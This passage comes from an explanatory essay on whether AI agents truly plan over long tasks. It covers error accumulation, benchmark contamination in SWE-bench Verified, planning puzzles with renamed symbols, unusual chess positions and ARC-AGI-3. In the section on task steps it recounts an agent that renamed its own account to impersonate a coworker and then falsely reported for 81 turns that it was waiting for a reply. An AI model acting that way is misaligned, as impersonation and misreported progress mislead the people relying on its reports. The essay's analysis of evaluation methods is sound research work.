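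The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models were continuing a pattern set by their own mistakes, so they edited the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the drop in accuracy was not just old errors carrying over.

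Models with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns when the record of their earlier answers had no errors, but they too did worse when it contained some. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models did not refer back to their old answers while reasoning, which may be why the errors did no harm.

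Reasoning also helped when a model had to add many numbers in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could add only a few, while its reasoning version, R1, could add over 100. With a required accuracy of 80%, GPT-5 reached 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may go further. The instructions gave every model the same steps, so the length of task that models can complete can differ about eighteenfold even when they don't have to choose the steps themselves.

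Adding numbers is much simpler than most work. A model can add them in any order, and it never has to choose among many possible actions. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

Zhao's experiments show that the same step can become harder when part of a longer task. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, a chain of calculations in which each step multiplied the previous result by one given number and added another. The model attempted 100 such problems in two versions, a chain of 24 steps and a chain of 48 that began with the same 24, with eight attempts at each version. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones. In a further experiment, most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a larger drop when Zhao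 compared chains of 48 and 96 steps.

Zhao found no evidence in METR's repeated runs that the hazard falls during a task, and for five leading models on the original suite it seemed to rise. But estimating the hazard from tasks of different lengths assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. The calculation chains show that this kind of assumption can fail, though nobody has tested it on METR's own tasks.

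In real work, an agent can also notice a mistake and repair it. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked. Some of this improvement is in execution, such as correcting a mistyped command. But an agent that gives up one approach and works out another is planning, because it revises its choice when the expected consequences change. Either kind of improvement could produce a longer horizon.

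Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the first harmful error in each of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the median run, it came less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In 56 runs the fault lay in a plan or a policy, so returning to an earlier point would only have repeated it. More careful execution would probably not have saved those runs. However, the sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover, and a language model did the labelling.

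### Steps a task requires and steps an agent takes

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. Instead of looking for Alex in the company chat, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The agent took 98 actions in total and completed none of the task.

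The number of steps an agent takes is a poor guide to the number a task requires. Repeated failures can turn a task that requires 20 operations into a run of 80, and an agent that takes few actions may have found an efficient route through a long task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon by the sequential decisions or actions it requires, regardless of which system attempts it.

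Human completion time includes the false starts of METR's baseliners, so a task could take them two hours but require only ten actions from someone who already knows which ones to take. An agent with that knowledge would complete the task about half the time if it got 93% of its actions right. That would count towards a two-hour horizon, although the agent would need neither unusual reliability nor much planning.

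*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that describes each task by the minimum number of useful actions it takes and the depth of its nested subgoals. Finding and buying a pair of wireless headphones under $200, for example, takes at least eight useful actions. A simple sequence of actions has a depth of 1, however long it is. A task that requires checking a condition, following one of two plans depending on the answer, and then combining the results has a depth of 3. An agent with good instructions could complete a long task of depth 1 by execution alone, but it would have more to plan in a deeper task.

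They then made tasks longer in a controlled way. In operating-system and database tasks, they added necessary steps, such as permission checks and filters. In web and simulated robot tasks, they joined several independent tasks into one, so an agent also had to switch between goals and avoid undoing earlier work. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted tasks in all four areas.

As tasks were extended, success generally held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply to a low level. The drop came after very few extensions on web tasks, and later on operating-system and database tasks. Planning errors and memory problems accounted for a substantial share of the failures. In one case, an agent set an online shop's filter to new goods and later put a refurbished item in the basket, although the instruction to buy new was still in its context.

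Success holds up and then collapses as tasks get longer, whereas it would fall by the same proportion with each added step if every step carried the same independent chance of failure. Longer tasks therefore seem to add difficulties beyond more chances to fail. Planning could be one of them, but so could keeping track of instructions or the kind of interference that Zhao found in longer calculations.

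HORIZON can't separate these possibilities, because each extension increased both the number of actions and the depth. Wang, Bai and colleagues measured depth by the number of subtasks they combined, but several independent subtasks don't necessarily require looking further ahead. The running sum isolates execution better because it adds steps without adding anything to plan. A matching test of planning would keep the number of required actions fixed and vary only how far ahead an agent must look to choose them.

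## How to detect remembered answers and templates

Success on a task that requires looking many steps ahead is poor evidence of planning if the agent learnt the solution in training. Testers therefore need to know how familiar the task was. Most leading developers keep their training data secret, so testers usually have to judge familiarity from what a model can recite, or from how well it performs when the task is changed.

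### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues, mostly bugs, from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix. It succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests. Both the issues and the original fixes are public, so a model's training data may include them, a problem researchers call contamination.

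OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination and faulty tests as the reasons.

To check the tests, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the issue never mentioned. For example, one problem's hidden tests called a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed. The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had struggled with, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

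Faulty tests that require an unstated detail can also expose contamination, because an agent that supplies the detail has probably seen it before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter in the web framework Django, "edit_only", that the issue did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1. An agent that reasons well but doesn't remember the parameter can fail this kind of test.

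### Asking for details the prompt leaves out

OpenAI also tested models' memory directly by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, to see if they would produce details they had not been given. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the issue for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of both from only a problem's ID number. Because GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed some of them, a separate model checked the strongest cases for hints.

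OpenAI gives examples of recall, and *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common it is. The researchers revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, while experts checked its answers for correct details it had not yet been given. Every model they tested recalled something specific about more than 65% of the problems, sometimes only a file name. Each model recalled lines of the fix or details of the hidden tests for more than 18% of the problems.

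Naming the right file is weak evidence that a model remembers the answer, since anyone who knows Django well could guess where a database bug is likely to be. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) therefore compared results on SWE-bench Verified with results on issues from seven other popular Python projects. They gave models only the text of an issue and asked which file needed changing. o3 named a correct file for 76% of the SWE-bench Verified issues, but for only a little over half of the others. The gap remained when they left out issues that mentioned a file path.

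This suggests o3 knew the benchmark's projects unusually well, much as METR's maintainers knew their own code, though it may not have known the fixes. An agent with this advantage can skip much of the search for a bug but still has to work out the fix.

Liang and colleagues also gave models only the lines of code just before each fix. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 31.6% of the problems. That is closer to recalling a stored answer, although a model could guess some short passages.

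A model that can recite a fix when prompted for it may not have used that memory when it solved the problem. One check is to compare the agent's solution with the original fix. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces another coding benchmark, found much less overlap than copying would produce. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes running the same problem in separate sessions to see whether the model keeps giving the same answer.

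Both checks can mislead. A model may remember the idea behind a fix and write new code for it, which would look original. A simple bug may have only one sensible fix, so every session would produce it even if the model had never seen it before. The answer may also be in the prompt. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a review by Aleithan and colleagues, who found the solution in the issue's text or comments for about a third of the successful fixes they examined.

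### Searching for leaked tasks

When a developer publishes its training data, researchers can search it for the test tasks. Most searches look for long stretches of identical text, so they miss reworded tasks. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for what they call semantic duplicates. A semantic duplicate may share almost no wording with a test task, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test task too. For example, two exercises may both ask for a program that flattens a nested list, with different descriptions and different code.

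Researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Standard filters, including those described by OpenAI, Anthropic and Olmo's developers, each removed less than 7% of the duplicates. A filter's failure to find duplicates of a task is therefore weak evidence that the task is new to a model.

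Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it improved as much on the half whose duplicates it had never seen. Stored answers can't explain the gain on that half, so the model had apparently learnt something like a template for MuSR puzzles. Its score on a different set of detective puzzles did not improve, but it was close to guessing on those, so they were a poor test of wider learning. Training on duplicates of MBPP problems, however, raised its score on another set of programming exercises from 55% to 67%.

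These were small models with extra training, so the effect may be larger or smaller in leading systems. Still, a model may keep much of the advantage it gained from leaked tasks even after a tester removes all of them from a benchmark.

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to look for leaks when the training data is secret. The method first checks whether a model can complete unusual pieces of code that recur within a project, which it could hardly guess unless it had trained on that project. If it can, the method then checks whether the project still contained the fix when the model's training data ended. Problems that meet both conditions count as probable leaks.

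Wu and colleagues applied this to the ten best SWE-bench Verified entries as of October 2025. Leaving out the probable leaks lowered overall success rates by 5 to 12% of their original value. On problems that take an engineer one to four hours, rates fell by 20 to 29%. They conclude that models rely more on memory as problems get harder. If so, contamination would lengthen time horizons in particular, because it would help most with the longest tasks.

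But only 21 to 25 of the 42 problems in that group remained after the filtering. The top entry passed 19 of 42 before filtering and 9 of 25 after, and two more passes would nearly have restored its original rate. The remaining problems may also differ from the ones removed, since many remained because developers later removed or rewrote the original fix.

The effect of leaks seems to be shrinking. For the best entry with each model, the overall drop was 42.5% for a 2023 model and 5.2% for a 2025 model. Exposure to a fix also doesn't guarantee success. All ten leading entries failed 30 problems whose fixes were probably in their training data, most often because they could not find the faulty code.

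### Comparing old tasks with new ones

A simpler approach is to compare a model's success on tasks published before and after its training ended. A model can't have stored the answer to a problem that didn't exist when it was trained. According to *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), the original 2023 SWE-bench paper found no link between an issue's date and its difficulty. But Liang and colleagues found that later models named the right file less often for newer issues, even when the issues came from the same 12 projects.

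However, models may do worse on newer tasks because those tasks are harder. In experiments by Chen, Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 problems that appeared after its release. The newer problems came from a different benchmark, so the gap can't all be attributed to memory. Using recent tasks also doesn't rule out templates, because a bug reported yesterday may need the same repair as thousands of earlier ones.

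### Changing the names

Testers can avoid the problem of unequal tasks by altering a task and running both versions. If they change only surface features, such as names and wording, the original solution still works with its details adjusted to match. These changes should hurt an agent that relies on a remembered answer, but not one that relies on a template.

Chen, Yang and colleagues did this with SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions throughout each project, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug. Django's "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite". Automatic tests confirmed that the reordered and rewritten code worked as before and still had the bug.

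| Model | Success on original code | Success on altered code | Increase in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 81% |

The Gemini model attempted only the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage, which may be why its success fell the most. For the other three models, new names alone lowered success by 6 to 7.4 percentage points, while rewording the issue lowered it by at most 2 points. The researchers categorized the actions of two models and found that over four fifths of the extra actions were spent exploring the project. On one Django problem, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same fix both times.

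New names could make code harder for anyone to follow, because good names explain what the code does. To check this, Chen, Yang and colleagues altered the 110 newer problems in the same way. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of the 110 problems (17.3%) in each version, which suggests that the drop on SWE-bench Verified came from lost familiarity. But with so few problems solved, they could have missed a moderate effect, and they ran this control on only one model.

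Researchers have been making similar changes to mathematics problems for longer. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by putting new values into school-level word problems, and models' results varied between versions of the same problem. Surface changes seem to matter less now. *GeoLaux* (2025) reports no significant change in models' results when the numbers in 159 geometry problems were altered, and the models almost never gave the answers to the original problems. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) cites a 2026 test by Golikov and colleagues, in which leading models largely coped with 13 kinds of textual change to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

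### Changing the correct solution

An agent with a good template can pass all of these tests, so a tester also needs to change the task in ways that make the usual method fail, as with the small disk in the online shop's database task.

*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes altered mathematics problems that include both types of change. The simple versions keep the original solution method, and the hard ones make it fail. A model that passes the simple versions but fails the hard ones may be applying the method without checking that it fits. However, the hard versions usually also need more advanced work, so a model could fail them for that reason alone. *RIDE* (2025) has the same limitation. It reports that even GPT-5 did worse on rewritten competition problems, but the rewriting was meant to make them harder.

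*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) avoids this by slightly changing one condition in elementary problems, such as well-known riddles and puzzles. The altered problems are still easy, but the performance of leading models in early 2025 could fall by more than half. Adding instructions or a few worked examples did not fix this. The benchmark is in Chinese, though a preliminary test in English suggested a similar pattern.

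A tester can also write problems that suggest a familiar but wrong solution, as psychologists did when they studied the Einstellung effect in chess players. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 5,383 pairs of medical cases. One case in each pair is a typical example of a disease. The other keeps most of the patient's story but changes the few findings that distinguish the disease from a similar one, so the correct diagnosis changes. A model is misled if it diagnoses the typical case correctly but gives the same diagnosis for the altered one.

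Models that did well on the typical cases often fell into the trap. A model counts as trapped only on pairs where it got the typical case right, so a lack of basic medical knowledge probably doesn't explain these errors. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1%. But they were judging the quality of the cases, which is easier than diagnosing them without knowing that something had changed.

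A similar test for coding agents could use the online shop. The tester would put a well-written script for the standard method in the project's folder and give the server too little disk space to run it. An agent that checks the consequences would reject or adapt the script, while one that relies on recognition would probably run it.

### Why people must attempt the altered task

When an agent succeeds less often on altered tasks, it may have relied on familiarity with the originals, or the altered tasks may be harder. Testers can separate these explanations by timing people on both versions and using those times to calculate the agent's horizon on each. The agent's familiarity ratio is its horizon on familiar tasks divided by its horizon on matched unfamiliar ones.

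The following numbers are illustrative. An agent has a 4-hour horizon on familiar tasks and a steepness of 0.86. On tasks that take people 60 minutes, METR's curve predicts a success rate of 77%. A tester alters these tasks so that the usual method fails, and people now need 90 minutes. The extra length alone should lower the agent's success to 70%, but it passes only 45%. Solving METR's formula for the horizon gives

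$$h = t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/b} = 90 \times \left(\frac{0.45}{0.55}\right)^{1/0.86} \approx 71 \text{ minutes}$$

The familiarity ratio is 240/71, or 3.4. This assumes that the steepness is the same for both versions. With a success rate of 45%, the result depends heavily on how long people take:

| Human completion time of the altered task | Expected success | Implied horizon | Familiarity ratio |
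|---|---|---|---|
| 60 min | 77% | 48 min | 5.1 |
| 90 min | 70% | 71 min | 3.4 |
| 3 h | 56% | 2 h 23 min | 1.7 |
| 5 h | 45% | 4 h | 1.0 |

A tester who skipped the human attempts and assumed that the altered tasks still took people 60 minutes would get a ratio of 5.1. If people actually needed five hours, the change in length would explain the whole drop, and the agent would show no special dependence on familiar tasks.

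People also rely on familiar methods and may slow down when those methods fail. A ratio of 1 therefore means that the agent loses no more from the change than people do, and the agent may still use templates.

Estimating the ratio precisely also requires many tasks. If the 45% came from 40 altered tasks with one attempt each, the true rate could plausibly lie between 30% and 60%. That uncertainty alone would put the ratio between about 1.7 and 7.

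The same formula gives a rough estimate of renaming's effect on SWE-bench Verified. With a steepness of 0.86, the drops that Chen, Yang and colleagues measured correspond to ratios between 1.4 and 2.0, assuming people would need no more time with the altered code. Nobody reported timing people on it, and any extra time they needed would lower these ratios. The ratios also don't measure how much the models depend on templates, because the alterations left the original solutions valid.

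### Whether training can inflate METR's horizons

METR's suite is better protected against remembered answers than SWE-bench Verified, because most of its tasks do not have public solutions. When METR removed the tasks that do, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by a factor of 1.7. That factor is not a familiarity ratio, because the remaining tasks were not matched to the removed ones.

Keeping solutions private does less to stop a model from learning templates than to stop it from remembering answers. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from late 2025, points out that METR published a description of every HCAST task. Many of those that take about one to four hours were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning problems. A developer could write or buy thousands of similar tasks and train a model on them without seeing METR's own. Only 14 tasks in the original suite took between one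 and four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons lay for most of 2025, so passing one or two more could noticeably raise a model's horizon.

Developers have commercial reasons to train models in these fields, and the critique's author does not accuse them of trying to raise their METR results. The author thinks this commercially motivated training is why the horizons may not carry over to other work. Such training may also produce real skill. A model that has practised on thousands of machine-learning problems may well be better at machine learning, even if it still struggles with a problem that needs a new method.

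METR has conceded much of this. In a reply to the critique, one of the original paper's authors listed the small number and limited range of tasks among their own top concerns. In January 2026, METR added that developers can train models on any task that a program can score. To avoid overestimating what models can do in practice, METR would have to make its own tasks more realistic than those training tasks, and it considers this hard to do.

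METR's staff did reject a different claim in the critique, that the curve METR fits almost guarantees a steady trend. One staff member showed that a different curve still gave exponential growth, and explained that the trend arises because the tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of the time humans take and models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. This is a good defence of the calculation, but raw scores could be rising steadily because developers keep training on more tasks of the same kinds.

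One remedy is to keep writing new types of task. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, asked why METR had not paid for more long tasks. METR's staff replied that money was not the only obstacle. The incomplete set of human times for HCAST and RE-Bench had already taken several researcher-years. METR had also worked with the research organisation Epoch AI on MirrorCode, a new set of long programming tasks, and models could do some of them before the set was finished. The longer tasks that METR has since added mostly lack measured human times, so a familiarity ratio for them would be unreliable.

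### What a pass or a failure leaves open

An agent that passes an altered task may still be using a template, but a more general one, such as a template that picks between two standard methods by checking the free disk space. The tester can then add a condition under which neither method works, but the agent may have learnt a third method that does. Each pass rules out narrower templates, but there could always be a broader one that explains all the passes. These tests are therefore better at showing how far an agent's competence extends than how it chooses its actions.

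Failures are ambiguous for a different reason. When one condition of a well-known riddle is changed, a model may treat the change as a typo and answer the original version, as a person might. *Recitation over Reasoning* acknowledges this difficulty. A model that took every odd detail literally would handle real typos badly. An altered task may also be confusing in ways its writer didn't notice, which is another reason to have people attempt it.

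An agent's written reasoning can help show whether it relied on a remembered answer or template, although it may not fully explain how the agent reached its answer. In *MedEinst*, GPT-5 never mentioned the decisive symptoms in over 35% of its errors. In many of the others, it noted the symptoms but analysed them too little, or explained them away to keep the familiar diagnosis. Confusing wording might explain why the model overlooked a symptom, but it is a less likely explanation when the model restated the symptom correctly and still gave the usual answer.

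## Planning in unfamiliar settings

An altered task is still mostly familiar. Some researchers have tested AI systems on tasks where much less of their training should help: planning puzzles with meaningless names, chess positions that no game would produce, and invented games without instructions. AI systems have also solved problems in mathematics and computer science whose answers nobody knew.

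### Planning puzzles without meaningful names

Computer scientists have long studied planning as a formal problem. Each puzzle lists some objects, a starting state, a goal, and the conditions and effects of each available action. The solver must find a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, and a program can check every step. In the best-known puzzle, Blocksworld, the solver rearranges towers of blocks by moving one block at a time.

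Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues used Blocksworld in a series of papers that found language models very poor at planning. An early one, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), used problems with at most five blocks, and most needed eight steps or fewer. People solved 78% of them in a preliminary test. When the researchers retested InstructGPT-3 on problems it had solved, but with a different worked example in the prompt, its accuracy dropped sharply. A model that worked out the consequences of each move shouldn't depend so much on the example. GPT-4 also failed most of the Blocksworld tests in *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark from the same group.

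The researchers also made a "Mystery" version of Blocksworld, which replaces the usual words for actions and facts with misleading ones. The underlying puzzle is the same, so a search program solves it just as easily. In a follow-up paper of the same name, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), BLOOM, an open language model, solved none of 50 Mystery problems. According to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, solved 247 of 600 Mystery problems after seeing one example, and 224 of 600 with random names and no example. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 in both cases, taking about a quarter of a second per problem, while o1 took well over a minute.

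Newer models have nearly closed this gap on much harder problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 45 new problems for each of eight puzzles from an international planning competition. The largest Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks and needed over 1,000 steps. The models attempted each problem without tools, once with normal names and once with every name replaced by a random string. For comparison, the researchers ran Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition, for up to 30 minutes per problem.

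| Solver | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The loss from renaming was smaller in the stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer problems after renaming, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer. But Gemini's reasoning was much longer on the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

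Recognising the puzzles doesn't explain why renaming hurt Gemini so little. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight puzzles, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure alone. But its total fell by 7 on both the four puzzles it often recognised (from 104 to 97) and the four it never did (from 141 to 134).

Gemini could still have produced many of its solutions from a template. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, a well-known method that works whatever the blocks are called. Its lead over Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner, came largely from Childsnack and Spanner, two puzzles with repetitive solutions. On the other six puzzles, with normal names, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 problems and Gemini solved 156. In Sokoban, where a careless push can make a problem unsolvable, Scorpion Maidu solved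 22 and Gemini solved 15.

Even a solver with a good method has to keep track of what each action changes. Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. Plans that long require very reliable execution, and at least some planning wherever the standard method doesn't determine the next step. But the puzzles are easier than real work in one important way, because the prompt states every rule in full.

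### Chess positions that no game would produce

Chess also has fixed, fully known rules, and researchers can make a position unfamiliar without changing the rules. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested language models on 500 common, 500 unusual and 500 random positions. The common positions had each appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The unusual positions came from ten random legal moves by each side and did not appear in the database. For the random positions, the researchers scattered the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side over the board.

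Each model received a chess position as a short line of text and had to name the best move. The chess program Stockfish evaluated the position before and after that move. The drop in value, measured in hundredths of a pawn, is the centipawn loss. A loss below 10 means the move is about as good as Stockfish's choice, and a loss far above 100 is a blunder. Pleiss and colleagues capped the loss at 1,000 and gave an illegal move the full 1,000, because it would forfeit the game.

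| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 14 | 0.2% | 35 | 2.2% |
| Unusual | 207 | 8.2% | 434 | 17.0% |
| Random | 729 | 51.6% | 830 | 72.0% |

OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 showed the same pattern. With little or no reasoning, each made illegal moves in at least 70% of the random positions. Even when the researchers counted only legal moves, these models did no better there than a program that picks legal moves at random.

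Larger losses on random positions are weak evidence of reliance on memory, because those positions may simply be harder. The average loss of Leela Chess Zero, a specialised program that searches, also ranged from about 4 to 54 across the three kinds of position. The illegal moves are stronger evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. A chess master loses most of the usual memory advantage when pieces are placed at random, but still remembers how a knight moves. Not all trained networks have this problem. The small chess network described earlier, which played without search, kept to the rules in very strange positions.

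Even so, following the rules probably takes more work in a random position. Exposed kings make checks more likely, and a player in check may have only a few legal moves. In one example, White was in check, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning both chose moves that left it in check. The models may also have had trouble reading the text encoding of such an unusual board. Pleiss and colleagues did not try other ways of presenting the positions or test people.

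GPT-5 played much better with more reasoning. With moderate rather than minimal reasoning, its average loss fell from roughly 50 to 12 on common positions and from roughly 850 to 300 on random ones. It also made fewer illegal moves. In the example above, it identified the check but chose a losing move.

Pleiss and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps models use what they already know. They point out that the proportional improvement was smaller on random positions (65%) than on common ones (77%), even though GPT-5 wrote about five times as much reasoning on the random ones. This reading is debatable, because the absolute improvement was more than ten times as large on random positions, and a harder position should require more calculation from any player. If reasoning only helped GPT-5 retrieve familiar moves, it probably would not have helped so much on boards that resemble nothing in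 its training.

The study is also a poor guide to current models. The researchers tested the GPT models in autumn 2025 and the others in March 2026, and compared different companies' models only at the lowest reasoning settings. A limit on answer length cut off 200 of Claude's 500 answers on random positions. Without those answers, Claude's rate of illegal moves on random positions falls from 72% to 54%, still far above its rate on common positions.

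### Games without instructions

In the planning puzzles and in chess, the model knows the rules from the start. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 short games from the ARC Prize Foundation, players have to discover them. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what the controls do or how to win. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then plan how to reach the goal. Later levels often add new rules to combine.

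*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games that the designers tried to make unlike existing video games and unlike one another. They checked whether one program could solve two of the games and be less than half as long as two separate solutions, which would mean the games were probably too similar. They also kept 110 of the games private and deliberately made these harder than the 25 public ones and different from them.

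ARC-AGI-3 scores players by how few actions they need. If the typical successful person completes a level in *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as a person scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a level that the AI doesn't complete scores zero. This makes blind trial and error expensive, so a high score is better evidence of planning than a simple pass would be.

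When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation contrasted such results with people's ability to solve all of the games. Both figures need careful interpretation. An AI that completed only the first of five levels in every game, using three times as many actions as a person, would score about 0.7%. The 100% figure for people means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum writer momom2 objects that the scoring nearly guarantees a high human score and punishes anything slightly below it. Still, the typical member of the public did far better than any AI at the time.

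Much of the early failure was a memory problem. The official test software discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. As a game went on, the record also lost its oldest moves. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarise its history when it grew too long. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

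ARC Prize then started to report results with both kinds of memory. Scores on the private games rose within months:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Memory between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Notes only |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Notes only |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Notes only |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Notes only |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Reasoning kept |
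| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not specified |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not specified |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Not specified |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The technology news site TNW, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two had different kinds of memory. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in two months.

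GPT-6 Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is some of the clearest evidence of planning by a language model. With its reasoning kept, it used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes some of its notes. In a game about adjustable coloured bars, it wrote down which bars to extend and shorten, by how much and in what order. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze with guards, then added the guards' movements and checked its predictions against the game. This closely fits the definition of planning, since the model chose its actions by their expected consequences and corrected its expectations when they were wrong.

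Training on similar games could explain part of the rise. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could train a model on huge numbers of generated lookalike games, and its designers believe something like this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. When they tested Gemini 3 on one of those, the model used the correct code for matching numbers to colours, although the prompt had never mentioned it. Developers had also had examples of ARC-AGI-3 games since July 2025. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they trained on lookalikes, so the high scores don't prove that the games were as new to the models as they were to people.

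Broad practice with games would still have to produce something quite flexible, because the private games have different rules from the public ones and a narrow template easily fails when the rules change. Researchers at Duke University built software to help models play, using three of the public games as a guide. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one version of another game, but stayed at 0% on yet another game. Today's leading models do well on nearly every private game.

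Other recent models still do badly on the interactive games in ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released in November, scored only 2.6% on them, though it scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of static puzzles with worked examples. ARC Prize does not treat success on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of general intelligence, because the games are small, have definite goals and always respond to an action in the same way.

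### Problems that nobody had solved

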